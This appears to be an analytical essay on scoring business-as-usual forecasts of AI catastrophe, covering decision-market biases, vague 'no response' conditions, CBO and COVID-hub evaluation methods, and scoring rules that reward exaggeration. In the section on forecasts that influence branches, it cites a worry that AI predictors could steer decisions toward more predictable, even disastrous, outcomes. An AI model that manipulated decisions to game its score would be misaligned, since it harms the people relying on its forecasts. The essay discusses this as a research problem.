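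The closing prices were correct because everyone knew by then what B was. Flipping the coin with the higher closing price would produce heads 59% + 41% × 60% = 83.6% of the time, much more often than choosing either coin in advance. The experiment confirmed dynomight's claim that honest traders can rank two options in the wrong order, and it also fits Hanson's claim that the bias disappears once the price reflects all the relevant information.

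dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day, the organizer draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading immediately, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The end of trading and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If trading ends first, B pays off with probability 59%. If the reveal comes first, B's contracts pay $1 or return the stake. The fair price of B before the reveal is therefore

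(0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59 × 1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74

The numerator is the chance that B's contracts pay out, and the denominator is the chance that the bets on B stand. If the organizer draws a 1 on the first day, B is trading at $0.74 and A at $0.60, so the organizer flips B, the worse coin. This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But B would also trade higher than a coin A with a 70% chance of heads, and flipping B would then lower the chance by 11 points.

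In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that prices in both versions are badly biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. In both, he points out, prices are set before information is revealed, and the decision comes last. He thinks real markets can avoid that order. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. In the coin example, the prices would be 60% for A, 59% for B and up to 83.6% for waiting, if waiting has no drawback and will reveal what kind of coin B is. Traders would therefore favor waiting, which is the right choice.

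This is a good answer for an organization that can decide at set times. Applied to AI, it would replace one four-year question with a series of short ones, such as how much the risk would rise if a government waited another month to act. The answers could guide each monthly decision. But adding them up would not give the risk of four years without a response, because traders in each new market would know what had happened so far and would expect the government to be free to act the following month.

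### A bias that traders create themselves

Hanson's defense assumes that the troublesome information comes from outside the market. In January 2026 another critic argued that traders can create the bias through their beliefs about each other, even when the market alone makes the decision. The critic's example was a giant bronze bull that would waste a small amount of public money. If traders think the market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, they expect welfare to be high if the bull is built, and their bids can get it approved.

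An AI law could fail for the opposite reason. Suppose traders think AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, the law would cut the chance of a disaster from 20% to 15%. If it is safe, the chance is zero either way. The law would therefore reduce the overall risk from 10% to 7.5%. The government has promised to pass it if the market shows a lower risk with the law. But each trader believes that prices would favor the law only if other traders had discovered that AI is dangerous, so each prices a disaster at 15% if the law passes and 10% if it does not. The law fails, and the market refunds every bet that was conditional on its passing, so nobody loses money on the mistaken belief.

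A rich trader who was sure that nobody else knew better could break the pattern by betting against a disaster under the law until the price fell below 10%. The law would then pass, and the trader would have sold contracts worth $0.075 on average for between $0.10 and $0.15. A commenter on dynomight's essay similarly points out that the distortion weakens for bids large enough to trigger the decision. The critic has shown that a market can settle on a bad policy for no outside reason, but real decision markets are too rare to show how often this would happen.

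The commenter's defense has a limit, which shows up in a hypothetical market on cancer treatments where one option is to amputate the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that scans will show this to be the best treatment, and otherwise it is a terrible idea. Traders can safely bid up the contract because they will get their money back unless the scans support amputation. The commenter concludes that the market may still choose the best treatment, but that its prices for unlikely treatments are unreliable. "No response" to a serious AI danger is similarly unlikely, so its price, which is the number a business-as-usual forecast is meant to supply, would be unreliable too.

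### Randomized decisions

The standard fix is to make some decisions at random. In dynomight's 2022 version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker does whatever seems best, using the market prices as advice if they wish. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Traders then make or lose money only when the decision is unrelated to the state of the world, so they have to price the interventional conditional, which is 15% in the four-variable example. In Hanson's 2006 version, the decision-maker rolls two dice, and a coin flip settles the policy if both show a one, which has a 1 in 36 chance of happening.

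Randomizing can do harm when the coin selects a bad policy. Hanson thinks canceling a good change at random does less harm than imposing a bad one, and suggests that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He argues that this should give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random, and it seems that they would. If prices are favorable for 60 of 100 proposals, the rule rejects three of those at random. The other 40 are rejected because of their prices, so only three of the 43 rejections are random. A bet that stands after any rejection would mostly reflect the 40 proposals with unfavorable prices.

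Random decisions also mean that few of the traders' bets count. With dynomight's die, a bet on what happens without a change counts one time in 40. An organizer with many questions can partly compensate by letting traders use the same money in every market. If a lottery will activate only one of 1,000 markets, traders can do this because their bets will count in at most one.

None of this can produce a world in which no country responds to AI danger. A board can make its own decision by rolling dice, but nobody can commit every government to a lottery, let alone the companies, insurers and members of the public whose actions may also count as responses. Such a commitment would not be credible either, because voters would demand action if the die called for inaction and a serious accident followed. Traders who expected the government to give in would price that in from the start. It would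 also be wrong to leave people exposed to a catastrophe just to improve a forecast. dynomight has the same reservation about a NATO no-fly zone over Ukraine, which he hopes nobody will decide by lottery.

Conditions about one company are easier to write but no easier to randomize. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) gives an example precise enough for a betting contract: the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and the outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. A company would be more likely to skip the safeguards if its tests suggested that the model was harmless, so a market price would probably understate the danger of skipping them in general. Randomizing the release would remove that bias but expose the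 public to an unacceptable risk. Abaluck wants AI forecasters with access to company data to estimate the probabilities, and he wants a high probability to trigger a pause. He acknowledges that forecasts of how regulation would change the risk matter more for decisions, but he thinks they depend too much on the details of the regulation.

Close votes can substitute for random decisions. Hanson has suggested election bets that stand only if the result is nearly even, when the winner is almost a matter of chance. Traders could similarly bet on AI accidents in a country where an AI bill passes or fails by a vote or two. This would avoid much of the selection, though a narrow defeat may have effects too, such as encouraging supporters to try again. The bets would also cover only one bill in one country.

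FutureSearch relies on careful wording instead. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It thinks, from experience rather than theory, that this works if a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A grant to a charity usually meets all four requirements, but "No government responds before 2031" meets none. FutureSearch says it has not fixed the problem in its own example about a pause on AI training.

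### Locked-up money and thin trading

Even traders who are content with the observational conditional have little reason to correct its price. The trader who staked $20 expected a profit of $2. If the market resolves in four years, a government bond paying 4% a year would earn $3.40 on the same money. With the price at 20%, the trader would expect the bet to beat the bond only if they thought the true probability was above 37%. If the chance of no response were 5% instead of 20%, that threshold would rise to 88%.

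Correcting a price that is too high is harder still. Someone who bets against a disaster at this price must put up $80 to win $20. Even a trader certain there would be no disaster would expect to gain only $4 over four years, while the same $80 in the bond would earn $13.59. An exchange that paid interest on stakes would remove this obstacle. Traders can't put play money in a bond, but they can still use it in markets that resolve next week instead.

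Small pricing errors also distort the conditional probability more when the condition is unlikely. Suppose there is a 2% chance of no response, and the security for "no response and a disaster" should cost $0.004, which implies a conditional probability of 20%. If the security trades at $0.006 instead, an error of a fifth of a cent that is easy to overlook, and the price of "no response" does not change, the implied probability rises to 30%.

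Conditional questions also divide traders' attention. Hanson notes that the number of possible conditionals grows roughly with the square of the number of events, so 100 events give almost 10,000. He proposes an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price, with a sponsor covering its limited losses. In one version, a trader who changes the probability receives the log score of the new probability minus that of the old. Moving it from 20% to 30% earns 0.405 points if the disaster happens and loses 0.134 if it does not. If the sponsor pays $1,000 per point, a trader who believes the probability is 30% expects to gain about $28 if the bet is sure to stand, but less than $6 if there is an 80% chance of a refund. The program will always take the other side of a trade, but traders still may not study the question.

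Thin markets can stay wrong for some time. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports a field experiment that placed random bets on existing Manifold markets. According to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), the bets affected prices for weeks, especially in markets with fewer traders and less volume. Manifold's markets are well calibrated overall, so the problem mainly affects obscure ones, such as the near-extinction market with two traders. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists many markets on AI catastrophe and warns that a number of them are illiquid, meaning that it is hard to trade without moving the price. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026) observes that many of the most important questions are long-term, conditional or hard to resolve, while sports betting offers quicker profits.

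### Bets on a catastrophe

*Probability of AI caused disaster* points out that traders have a reason to bet against human extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet for it. Some markets avoid this problem by assuming survival. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves N/A if everyone is dead, so its prices can be used to compare explanations for survival but not to estimate the chance of survival.

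Smaller catastrophes can have a similar effect. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* noted that the market effectively covers only disasters that kill about half a billion people but leave Manifold able to settle bets. Suppose traders think that, without a response, the chance of disaster is 20%, but expect the exchange to collapse in a quarter of those disasters, wiping out all stakes. A bet on disaster would then pay off in only 15% of the futures without a response, so its price would be at most about $0.15.

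Even if the exchange survives, the price depends on how much traders would value money after the disaster. If they expect a dollar to be worth half as much to them, because there is less to buy, a 20% risk has a price of 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or 11%. But people who expect to lose their jobs or savings might value the payout more, as they do with insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to them, the price would be 33%. For a disaster at the Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion in losses, most exchanges would still be operating and these corrections would probably be small, but for extinction, the price is almost no evidence of what traders believe.

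## Checking a forecast whose condition did not hold

If an organizer voids every question whose condition fails, the forecasting record includes only questions whose condition held. That record can mislead even when forecasters have no influence over the response, because responses are more common in dangerous futures than in safe ones.

Suppose forecasters face many unrelated questions with the same probabilities as the four-variable example. The question "How likely is a catastrophe if nobody responds?" gets a score 65% of the time, and 6.0% of the scored cases end in catastrophe. One forecaster always answers 6%, the observational conditional. Another always answers 15%, the interventional conditional, which a minister needs when drawing up a policy in advance. Their expected Brier losses on each scored question are:

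- answering 6%: 0.060 × 0.94² + 0.940 × 0.06² = 0.056
- answering 15%: 0.060 × 0.85² + 0.940 × 0.15² = 0.064

The second forecaster scores worse by about 0.008 per scored question. Chance can obscure a gap that small at first, but about 110 scored questions would typically be enough to make it statistically significant. The second forecaster would also look badly calibrated, since only 6% of the events they forecast at 15% would happen. The scoring rule is working properly, because the question as worded is about the observational conditional. But a platform that ranked the two by score would direct the minister to the forecaster whose number is less useful.

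A more specific question avoids this conflict. If a warning appears and nobody responds, the risk is 38.7% on both readings, because in this model only the warning links the danger to the response. But a warning goes unanswered in only 3% of futures, so an organizer who wanted 30 scored answers would have to ask nearly 1,000 questions and void the rest.

An organizer who records whether each scored question involved a warning can also correct the estimate for the broader question. Weighting the cases with and without a warning as before recovers the 15%. But only 31 of 1,000 questions involve an unanswered warning, and the 12 catastrophes among them account for four-fifths of the estimate, so chance alone could easily move it by three percentage points.

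Reweighting cannot help with a branch that never occurs. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about every branch that has some chance of occurring, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the branches that have none. If every warning brings a response, a forecaster who puts the risk after an unanswered warning at 10% will always get the same score as one who puts it at 90%.

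### Deciding whether a response has happened

The example treats a response as something that either happens or does not, but actual responses are often partial, temporary or limited to one use of AI. The Delphi condition rules out additional AI-specific mitigations by organizations and governments. Saeri and colleagues wrote it for a survey that nobody planned to score, and trying to apply it to the events of 2026 shows how much more a scored question would have to specify.

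On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, and officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). It disabled them for all customers, which was more than the order required (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A day later, both models were expected to return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to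 lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

The directive looks like an additional AI-specific mitigation, since a government restricted particular AI models on national security grounds. But export controls are an old power, so someone could call this use of them an existing practice. Because the directive lasted only 18 days, one judge might void the forecast permanently on June 12, while another might suspend it until June 30 and then let it continue. The condition also leaves unclear whether Anthropic's wider shutdown counts as a separate response by a company or as part of the government's response.

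The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, is harder still to classify. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December. The ban is new and specific to AI, but the law that introduced it also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An expert who had counted those duties as existing practice in 2025 would find that Europe had added one safeguard to business as usual but would lack several others for a year or more. The Delphi condition does not mention safeguards that governments delay or remove.

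The Delphi study used one condition for all 24 risks, so a strict judge who voided one forecast because of a law about fake nude images would also have to void the forecast for weapons and cyberattacks.

Companies acted too. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This was a voluntary, AI-specific measure by an organization, so it breaks the condition as literally worded. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Voiding a five-year forecast over such a small change would discard nearly all the evidence for almost no gain in accuracy.

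On the strictest reading, the June directive ended business as usual about nine months into the five-year period. An organizer could still score those nine months, but they contain little information. Suppose each forecast's risk is spread evenly over the five years. Nine months without a catastrophe would then be about 96.4% likely under the panel's 21.5% forecast for dangerous capabilities, and about 99.85% likely under a skeptic's forecast of 1%. Getting through those months without a catastrophe therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either forecast.

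### What a usable criterion needs

The Forecasting Research Institute had to decide whether the June directive resolved one of its own questions. In a survey that closed on June 10, it asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. The directive came two days later. The Institute ruled that the directive did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. If the government had issued the same order four days earlier, before the release, the question would probably have resolved yes.

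The Institute had fixed its criterion before the event, so it could apply the rule without deciding how much the directive mattered. The result may seem pedantic, since the directive took two of the most capable models in the world off the market, but a precise rule will exclude some important events. If a business-as-usual forecast had been conditional on "no major government restricts an initial release", its condition would still have held through June 2026, even though the world had clearly changed.

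A workable condition for "no response" has to name the actors, list the measures that count, set a threshold for size or duration, and give a date that separates existing measures from new ones. One version might be:

*The condition fails if, before the end of 2030, the US federal government, the EU, the UK or China keeps a legally binding measure in force for 30 days in a row that was not law on September 1, 2025, and that stops a company from training, releasing or selling access to a general-purpose AI model because of risks to safety or security.*

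| Event in 2026 | Delphi condition, read strictly | Example criterion |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on two models | Fails | Holds, because the directive lasted 18 days |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Fails | Holds, because the ban targets one use of AI |
| Anthropic's training delay | Fails | Holds, because no government required it |

A forecaster should give different probabilities of disaster under the two readings, because they cover different scenarios. Suppose there is a 5% chance of no response, a 45% chance of only minor responses and a 50% chance of a major response, and that the risk of disaster in these cases is 20%, 15% and 5% respectively. A forecast conditional on no response at all should be 20%, and it can be scored 5% of the time. A forecast conditional on no major response should be (0.05 × 20% + 0.45 × 15%) / 0.50 = 15.5%, and it can be scored half the time. The looser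 condition makes scoring ten times as likely, but the 15.5% includes the benefit of minor responses, so quoting it as the risk "if nobody does anything" would understate that risk by almost a quarter.

The list of measures should also fit the harm. For a forecast about biological weapons, a rule requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers could matter more than a law about chatbots, even though the rule isn't specific to AI. The organizer should appoint the judge and settle the rules in advance. After a disaster, a judge may be tempted to decide that a borderline response was too weak to count, or after years of calm, that it was strong enough. Either tendency would make the scored cases look more dangerous than the full set.

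### Scoring the weeks that matched

Even a well-written condition will often fail partway through the forecast period. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub found a way to score the part of a forecast that came before the failure. The Hub combined projections from several teams of epidemic modelers, who projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths up to a year ahead under stated assumptions. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared these projections with what happened.

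Between February 2021 and November 2022, the Hub published 14 rounds of projections, with four to nine teams in each. A typical round had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as a more or less transmissible variant. The organizers usually chose each pair of assumptions so that the true value would fall between them, and it did for 14 of the 19 uncertainties they could check.

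A projection can miss because its scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong. To isolate the second kind of error, Howerton and colleagues scored only "plausible scenario-weeks". They dropped every week after an unanticipated variant reached half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For each remaining week, they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccination and variants came closest to what happened, or two scenarios if they couldn't choose between them. This left 292 weeks, or 31% of all scenario-weeks. Unanticipated variants invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, and scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average. The Hub never released one further round because Omicron had already invalidated it.

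The remaining weeks still provided a lot of data, because the Hub had projections for every state and several outcomes. About 79% of reported case counts fell inside the combined projection's 95% intervals, which is short of the ideal 95% but above the typical individual model's 40%. The combined projection also had 46% less error for cases than a simple model in which cases stayed level. It was much weaker at predicting turning points, and identified only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing.

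Howerton and colleagues also tested whether their selection had worked. If the models were sound and the chosen scenarios were the right ones, projections from the plausible weeks should have scored better than the rest. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, some projections apparently scored well for the wrong reasons, for example because a mistaken assumption and a modeling error canceled out. Choosing the best-matching scenario afterwards also gives scenario projections an advantage over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. Howerton and colleagues suggest also rerunning the models with corrected assumptions. This is possible with a computer model but not with a panel of experts, who would already know what had happened.

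The method assumes that a model's accuracy in the weeks that matched is a fair guide to its accuracy in the weeks that didn't. This is doubtful even for Covid, because the weeks excluded from the round that did not account for Omicron include the Omicron surge. It is more doubtful for a business-as-usual forecast about AI. Viral mutation does not depend on whether health officials are paying attention, but the condition "no response" tends to fail because something alarming has happened. Scoring only the periods without a response would therefore measure accuracy in calm periods, which is the same selection that reduced 15% to 6%.

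The Hub also had trouble checking the assumption that most resembles "no response". Its early scenarios specified how far people would comply with measures such as distancing. Howerton and colleagues found no data detailed enough to show which scenario had come true, so they had to treat those scenarios as equally realistic. Vaccinations were much easier to check because the government counted them. Nobody keeps a comparable count of AI safeguards, and companies can add or remove many of them without telling anyone.

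An AI forecast could come closest to meeting the Hub's requirements if it covered a common harm over a short period. Online fraud is a good candidate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. Forecasters could project losses for each of the next four quarters under four scenarios, combining fast or slow AI progress with the presence or absence of a specified rule for banks. Each quarter, an organizer could score the projection whose scenario matched actual conditions. A catastrophe that happens once or never provides no such series, so scoring the matching periods would show only that it had not happened yet.

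### Adjusting for later laws

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) checks its budget projections without discarding the years in which their condition failed. The projections assume that current laws generally stay the same, but Congress changes the law nearly every year, so voiding every projection whose condition failed would leave almost none to check. Instead, CBO adds the estimated effect of each later law to the original projection and compares the adjusted figure with what happened.

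The adjustments are large. *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections* (Brady, 2019) cites CBO's 2019 evaluation of its projections since 1984, which found that later laws had added an average of 0.8% of GDP to the deficit in the first full year after a projection and 1.6% in the fifth. Brady compares these figures with average projection errors of 0.2% and 0.1%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in those averages, so Brady overstates the case in concluding that Congress is by far the largest source of inaccuracy. Ignoring whether errors were too high or too low, CBO put its typical error at 1% of GDP for the first year and 2% for the fifth, so the projections would have been well off even if Congress had done nothing.

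CBO adjusts for new laws but usually not for decisions by the president or federal agencies, because it can be hard to separate their effects from everything else. In 2025 the administration raised tariffs sharply. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties for the year, and the government collected $195 billion. CBO (2026) counts the difference as a projection error but also reports results without customs duties:

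| Projection of the 2025 deficit | Error with customs duties | Error without |
|---|---|---|
| Made in June 2024 | $214 billion too high | $95 billion too high |
| Made in January 2025 | $101 billion too high | $13 billion too low |

How one policy is classified can therefore decide whether a forecast looks good or mediocre. CBO has also made exceptions. *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections* (Swagel 2024), testimony to Congress by CBO's director, explains that the accuracy figures for 2023 left out the effects of a Supreme Court ruling on student loans because they were unusual in size and nature. It is better to publish the score both ways, as CBO did for tariffs, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.

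Two of CBO's conventions would help AI forecasters define business as usual. First, "current law" means the law as written, including changes already scheduled. A 2025 baseline would therefore have included the AI Act's later duties, and postponing them would have counted as a change. Second, when a federal agency publishes a proposed regulation, CBO includes it at a probability, often 50%. This makes the projection partly an all-things-considered forecast, but it means forecasters do not have to ignore a nearly finished rule.

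The method depends on knowing what each response did. Let B be the original projection, E the estimated effect of a later law and A the actual result. Let N be what would have happened without the law and T the law's true effect, so that A = N + T. The measured error is then

(B + E) − A = (B − N) + (E − T)

Only B − N measures how good the business-as-usual forecast was. The other term is the error in estimating the law's effect, and the measured error combines the two. Suppose a forecaster projects $50 billion in cybercrime losses under current law, a new law passes that should save $5 billion, and losses come to $60 billion. The adjusted forecast is $45 billion, so the measured error is $15 billion. If the law achieved nothing, only $10 billion of that error comes from the original forecast, and the other $5 billion comes from overestimating the law's effect. CBO had an error of this kind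 after a 2025 law changed the student loan program. The recorded savings were $23 billion smaller than CBO had estimated, and the shortfall became part of its projection error for that year.

CBO can tolerate this because it estimates the cost of each law around the time it passes, before anyone knows how the year will turn out, and because most laws change particular taxes or programs that it can analyze separately. Estimates of how much an AI law reduces risk have neither advantage so far. The gap between the Delphi study's two scenarios is an estimate of the effect of an unspecified package of measures. The AI Futures Project's figure of two to three days is closer to what CBO does, because it covers one specific measure and appeared within days of the announcement.

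For a single catastrophe, even careful estimates of how much each response reduced the risk would not make the business-as-usual forecast possible to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 20% without a response and thinks a new law removes three-quarters of it, while another says 50% and thinks the same law removes nine-tenths. After the law passes, both have an adjusted forecast of 5%. If no disaster follows, both get the same Brier loss, 0.0025, despite their different original forecasts. Applying an independent estimate of the law's effect to both forecasts would separate them. If the law removes three-quarters of the risk, for example, the adjusted forecasts would be 5% and 12.5%. But making that estimate would require knowing how often a disaster would have happened without the law.

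## Scoring rules for forecasts that influence which branch occurs

A business-as-usual forecast can alarm a government into acting, and the forecast then can't be scored because its condition no longer holds. A forecaster who understands this can exaggerate the danger of doing nothing, and nobody will be able to check the figure.

Suppose the risk of harm is 30% without a response and 5% with one, and the authorities respond if the published no-response risk reaches 40%. An honest forecaster publishes 30% and 5%. The authorities do nothing, the organizer scores the 30%, and the expected Brier loss is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster instead publishes 40% and 5%, the authorities respond. The organizer then voids the 40% and scores only the 5%, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The exaggeration cuts the expected loss by more than three-quarters. The record also shows no error,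 because the forecast is observationally correct (right about the branch that occurs) and the false 40% applies only to the branch that does not occur.

The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty split the expected loss into (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the reported probability and p the true one. The proof could ignore the second term because the report did not affect it. Here the report influences which branch occurs, and therefore which p applies. Since p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0 and 100%, a forecaster has a reason to steer the authorities toward whichever branch is easier to predict.

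The branch that is easier to predict can be the disastrous one. Suppose a catastrophe is 95% likely without a response and 50% likely with one, and the government will respond if the forecasts show that this would help. An honest forecaster prompts a response and has an expected loss of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that a response would leave the risk at 96% persuades the government to do nothing and has an expected loss of 0.0475. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one" and worries about this incentive in AI systems trained to make accurate predictions.

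Othman and Sandholm gave the original example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). A decision-maker chooses between two actions that lead to a good outcome with probability 50% and 25%, and always takes the one with the higher stated chance. Boeken and colleagues apply the Brier score to this example, negated so that higher is better. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for the better action steers the decision-maker to the worse one and expects about −0.19. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can rule out this kind of manipulation if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

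Forecasters rarely know the exact threshold at which a government will act, but they can gain from exaggerating without knowing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a response when the stated no-response risk is 30%, and each extra percentage point of stated risk raises that chance by half a point. The penalty for a small exaggeration grows with its square, while the benefit of making a response more likely grows in proportion to it, so some exaggeration always improves the expected score. With the risks in the first example, the best report is about 35%. It improves the expected score by only about 0.002, so a forecaster who dislikes lying might well report honestly.

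Markets create a slightly different temptation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Market prices imply a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, the market voids the bets on solar, and the correction earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point from correcting the solar price. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

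This trader wants the outcome to be the branch where market prices are most wrong, whether or not that branch is easy to predict. Similarly, a trader who knows that AI without a response is more dangerous than prices imply will be paid for that knowledge only if there is no response, and so has a reason to make responses look useless.

### Why no ordinary scoring rule is safe

If the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, giving one probability for each branch guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but forecasters may not want to report it. Boeken and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that forecasters may want to misreport even the probability for the branch that occurs.

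Write S(q, p) for the expected score of someone who reports q when the true probability is p. The theorem applies to any scoring rule for which there are two risks, p₀ and p₁, and a wrong forecast q such that

S(p₀, p₀) < S(q, p₁) < S(p₁, p₁)

The condition means that a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy branch scores better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. The Brier and log scores both meet it. According to the theorem, no rule that meets it is proper for every way the authorities might react to forecasts, even if the risk within each branch never depends on the forecast.

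The proof constructs authorities who respond only when the forecaster gets the easy branch wrong. A less artificial version uses the same risks of 30% without a response and 5% with one. Suppose the government distrusts forecasters who say a response would nearly eliminate the risk, and acts only if the stated risk with a response is at least 15%. An honest forecast leads to no response and an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 15% leads to a response and an expected loss of 0.0475 + 0.1² = 0.0575. The best-scoring forecast is wrong about what will happen after the response it causes.

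Making the decision partly random does not by itself make honest reporting the best strategy. If the government flips a coin a third of the time and otherwise follows its rule, an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.183, while one who reports 15% expects a loss of 0.083. The theorem also covers this case.

The result rules out a guarantee that honesty is always the best policy, but honesty can still be best under a particular government. If the authorities in the first example responded at 25% instead of 40%, an honest forecast of 30% would trigger the response, and exaggerating would gain nothing. An organizer who knew exactly how the authorities would react could check for such cases in advance, but nobody knows exactly how governments would react to forecasts about AI.

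### Dividing the score by the probability of the branch

Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being picked and dividing the mark for the picked question by its chance of being picked.

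For forecasts, let a be the branch that occurs, πₐ the probability that it would occur, qₐ the forecast for it and y the outcome. The forecaster receives

S(qₐ, y) / πₐ

A branch with probability πₐ contributes πₐ × S/πₐ = S to the expected score, so the forecaster expects the same total as if every branch occurred and was scored. With risks of 30% and 5%, an honest forecaster expects a total loss of 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575, no matter how the forecast shifts the odds of a response. Reporting 40% instead of 30% raises the expected loss by 0.01, so honesty is strictly better.

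This method rewards honesty about the no-response branch, which is what a business-as-usual forecast needs. But it requires every branch to have some chance of occurring after any forecast, and Chen and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable. If two experts disagree only about a branch that will never occur, any given report earns both of them the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it cannot match both experts' beliefs.

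The chance of no response may be small, but a small chance makes the scores erratic. If it is 5%, the organizer multiplies each no-response score by 20, which leaves the average unchanged because 0.05 × 20 = 1. The average squared score, or second moment, becomes 0.05 × 20² = 20 times what it would be if the branch were certain. An honest forecast of 30% for this branch loses nothing 95% of the time and either 1.8 or 9.8 points the other 5%. If the branch always occurred, about 320 questions would typically be enough to show that a forecaster who says 30% is better than one who says 40%. With a 5% chance of no response, it would take about 6,500.

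*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the weighted score into tradable securities. A winning security pays $1 divided by the probability of the action that the decision-maker takes. With a 5% chance of no response, a security for "no response and a disaster" pays $20. If the risk of disaster without a response is 30%, the security has a 1.5% chance of paying out and is worth 0.015 × $20 = $0.30, so its price can be read as the conditional risk. If there is a response, the buyer loses the 30 cents, whereas a called-off bet would be refunded.

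Traders have the same expected profit as under the weighted score, though their actual gains and losses differ. The advantage is mostly practical, since people already know how to buy securities, and traders pay their maximum possible loss up front. The decision-maker must still choose at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen.

That requirement excludes business-as-usual questions about AI, just as it did with randomized markets. An organizer could instead divide by an estimated probability of no response, but would have to estimate how that probability changes with each possible forecast. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether the weighted score can be estimated without bias.

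Even a perfect estimate of the chance of no response would not remove the selection problem. In the four-variable model, that chance is 0.652. Dividing every no-response score by 0.652 scales them all equally, so the forecast with the best expected score is still the observational probability, 6.0%, rather than the interventional probability, 15%.

### Paying the expert a share of the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give the expert the same goal as the decision-maker. The expert recommends an action, the decision-maker takes it, and the expert is rewarded through shares in the decision-maker's utility, a number that measures how much the decision-maker values the outcome.

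Suppose the authorities value a future with no disaster and no response at 100 points. A disaster costs 80 points and a response costs 10. With the risks from the first example:

- without a response, the expected value is 100 − 0.3 × 80 = 76
- with a response, it is 90 − 0.05 × 80 = 86

An expert whose shares pay $1 per point will recommend a response. To learn how good the expert thinks the recommendation is, the authorities can offer shares one at a time at rising prices. The expert buys until the price passes $86, which reveals the value the expert expects each share to have. Measured in points, the forecaster who exaggerated to 40% helped the authorities, because their threshold for acting was too high.

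Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is all the authorities can learn if they want to be sure of a good recommendation. The authorities cannot also give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the probability of a particular outcome. A 10% chance of losing 80 points and an 80% chance of losing 10 points have the same expected loss, so the expert earns the same for reporting either one. Any bonus for accuracy about such details would tempt some experts to recommend a more predictable action over a better one.

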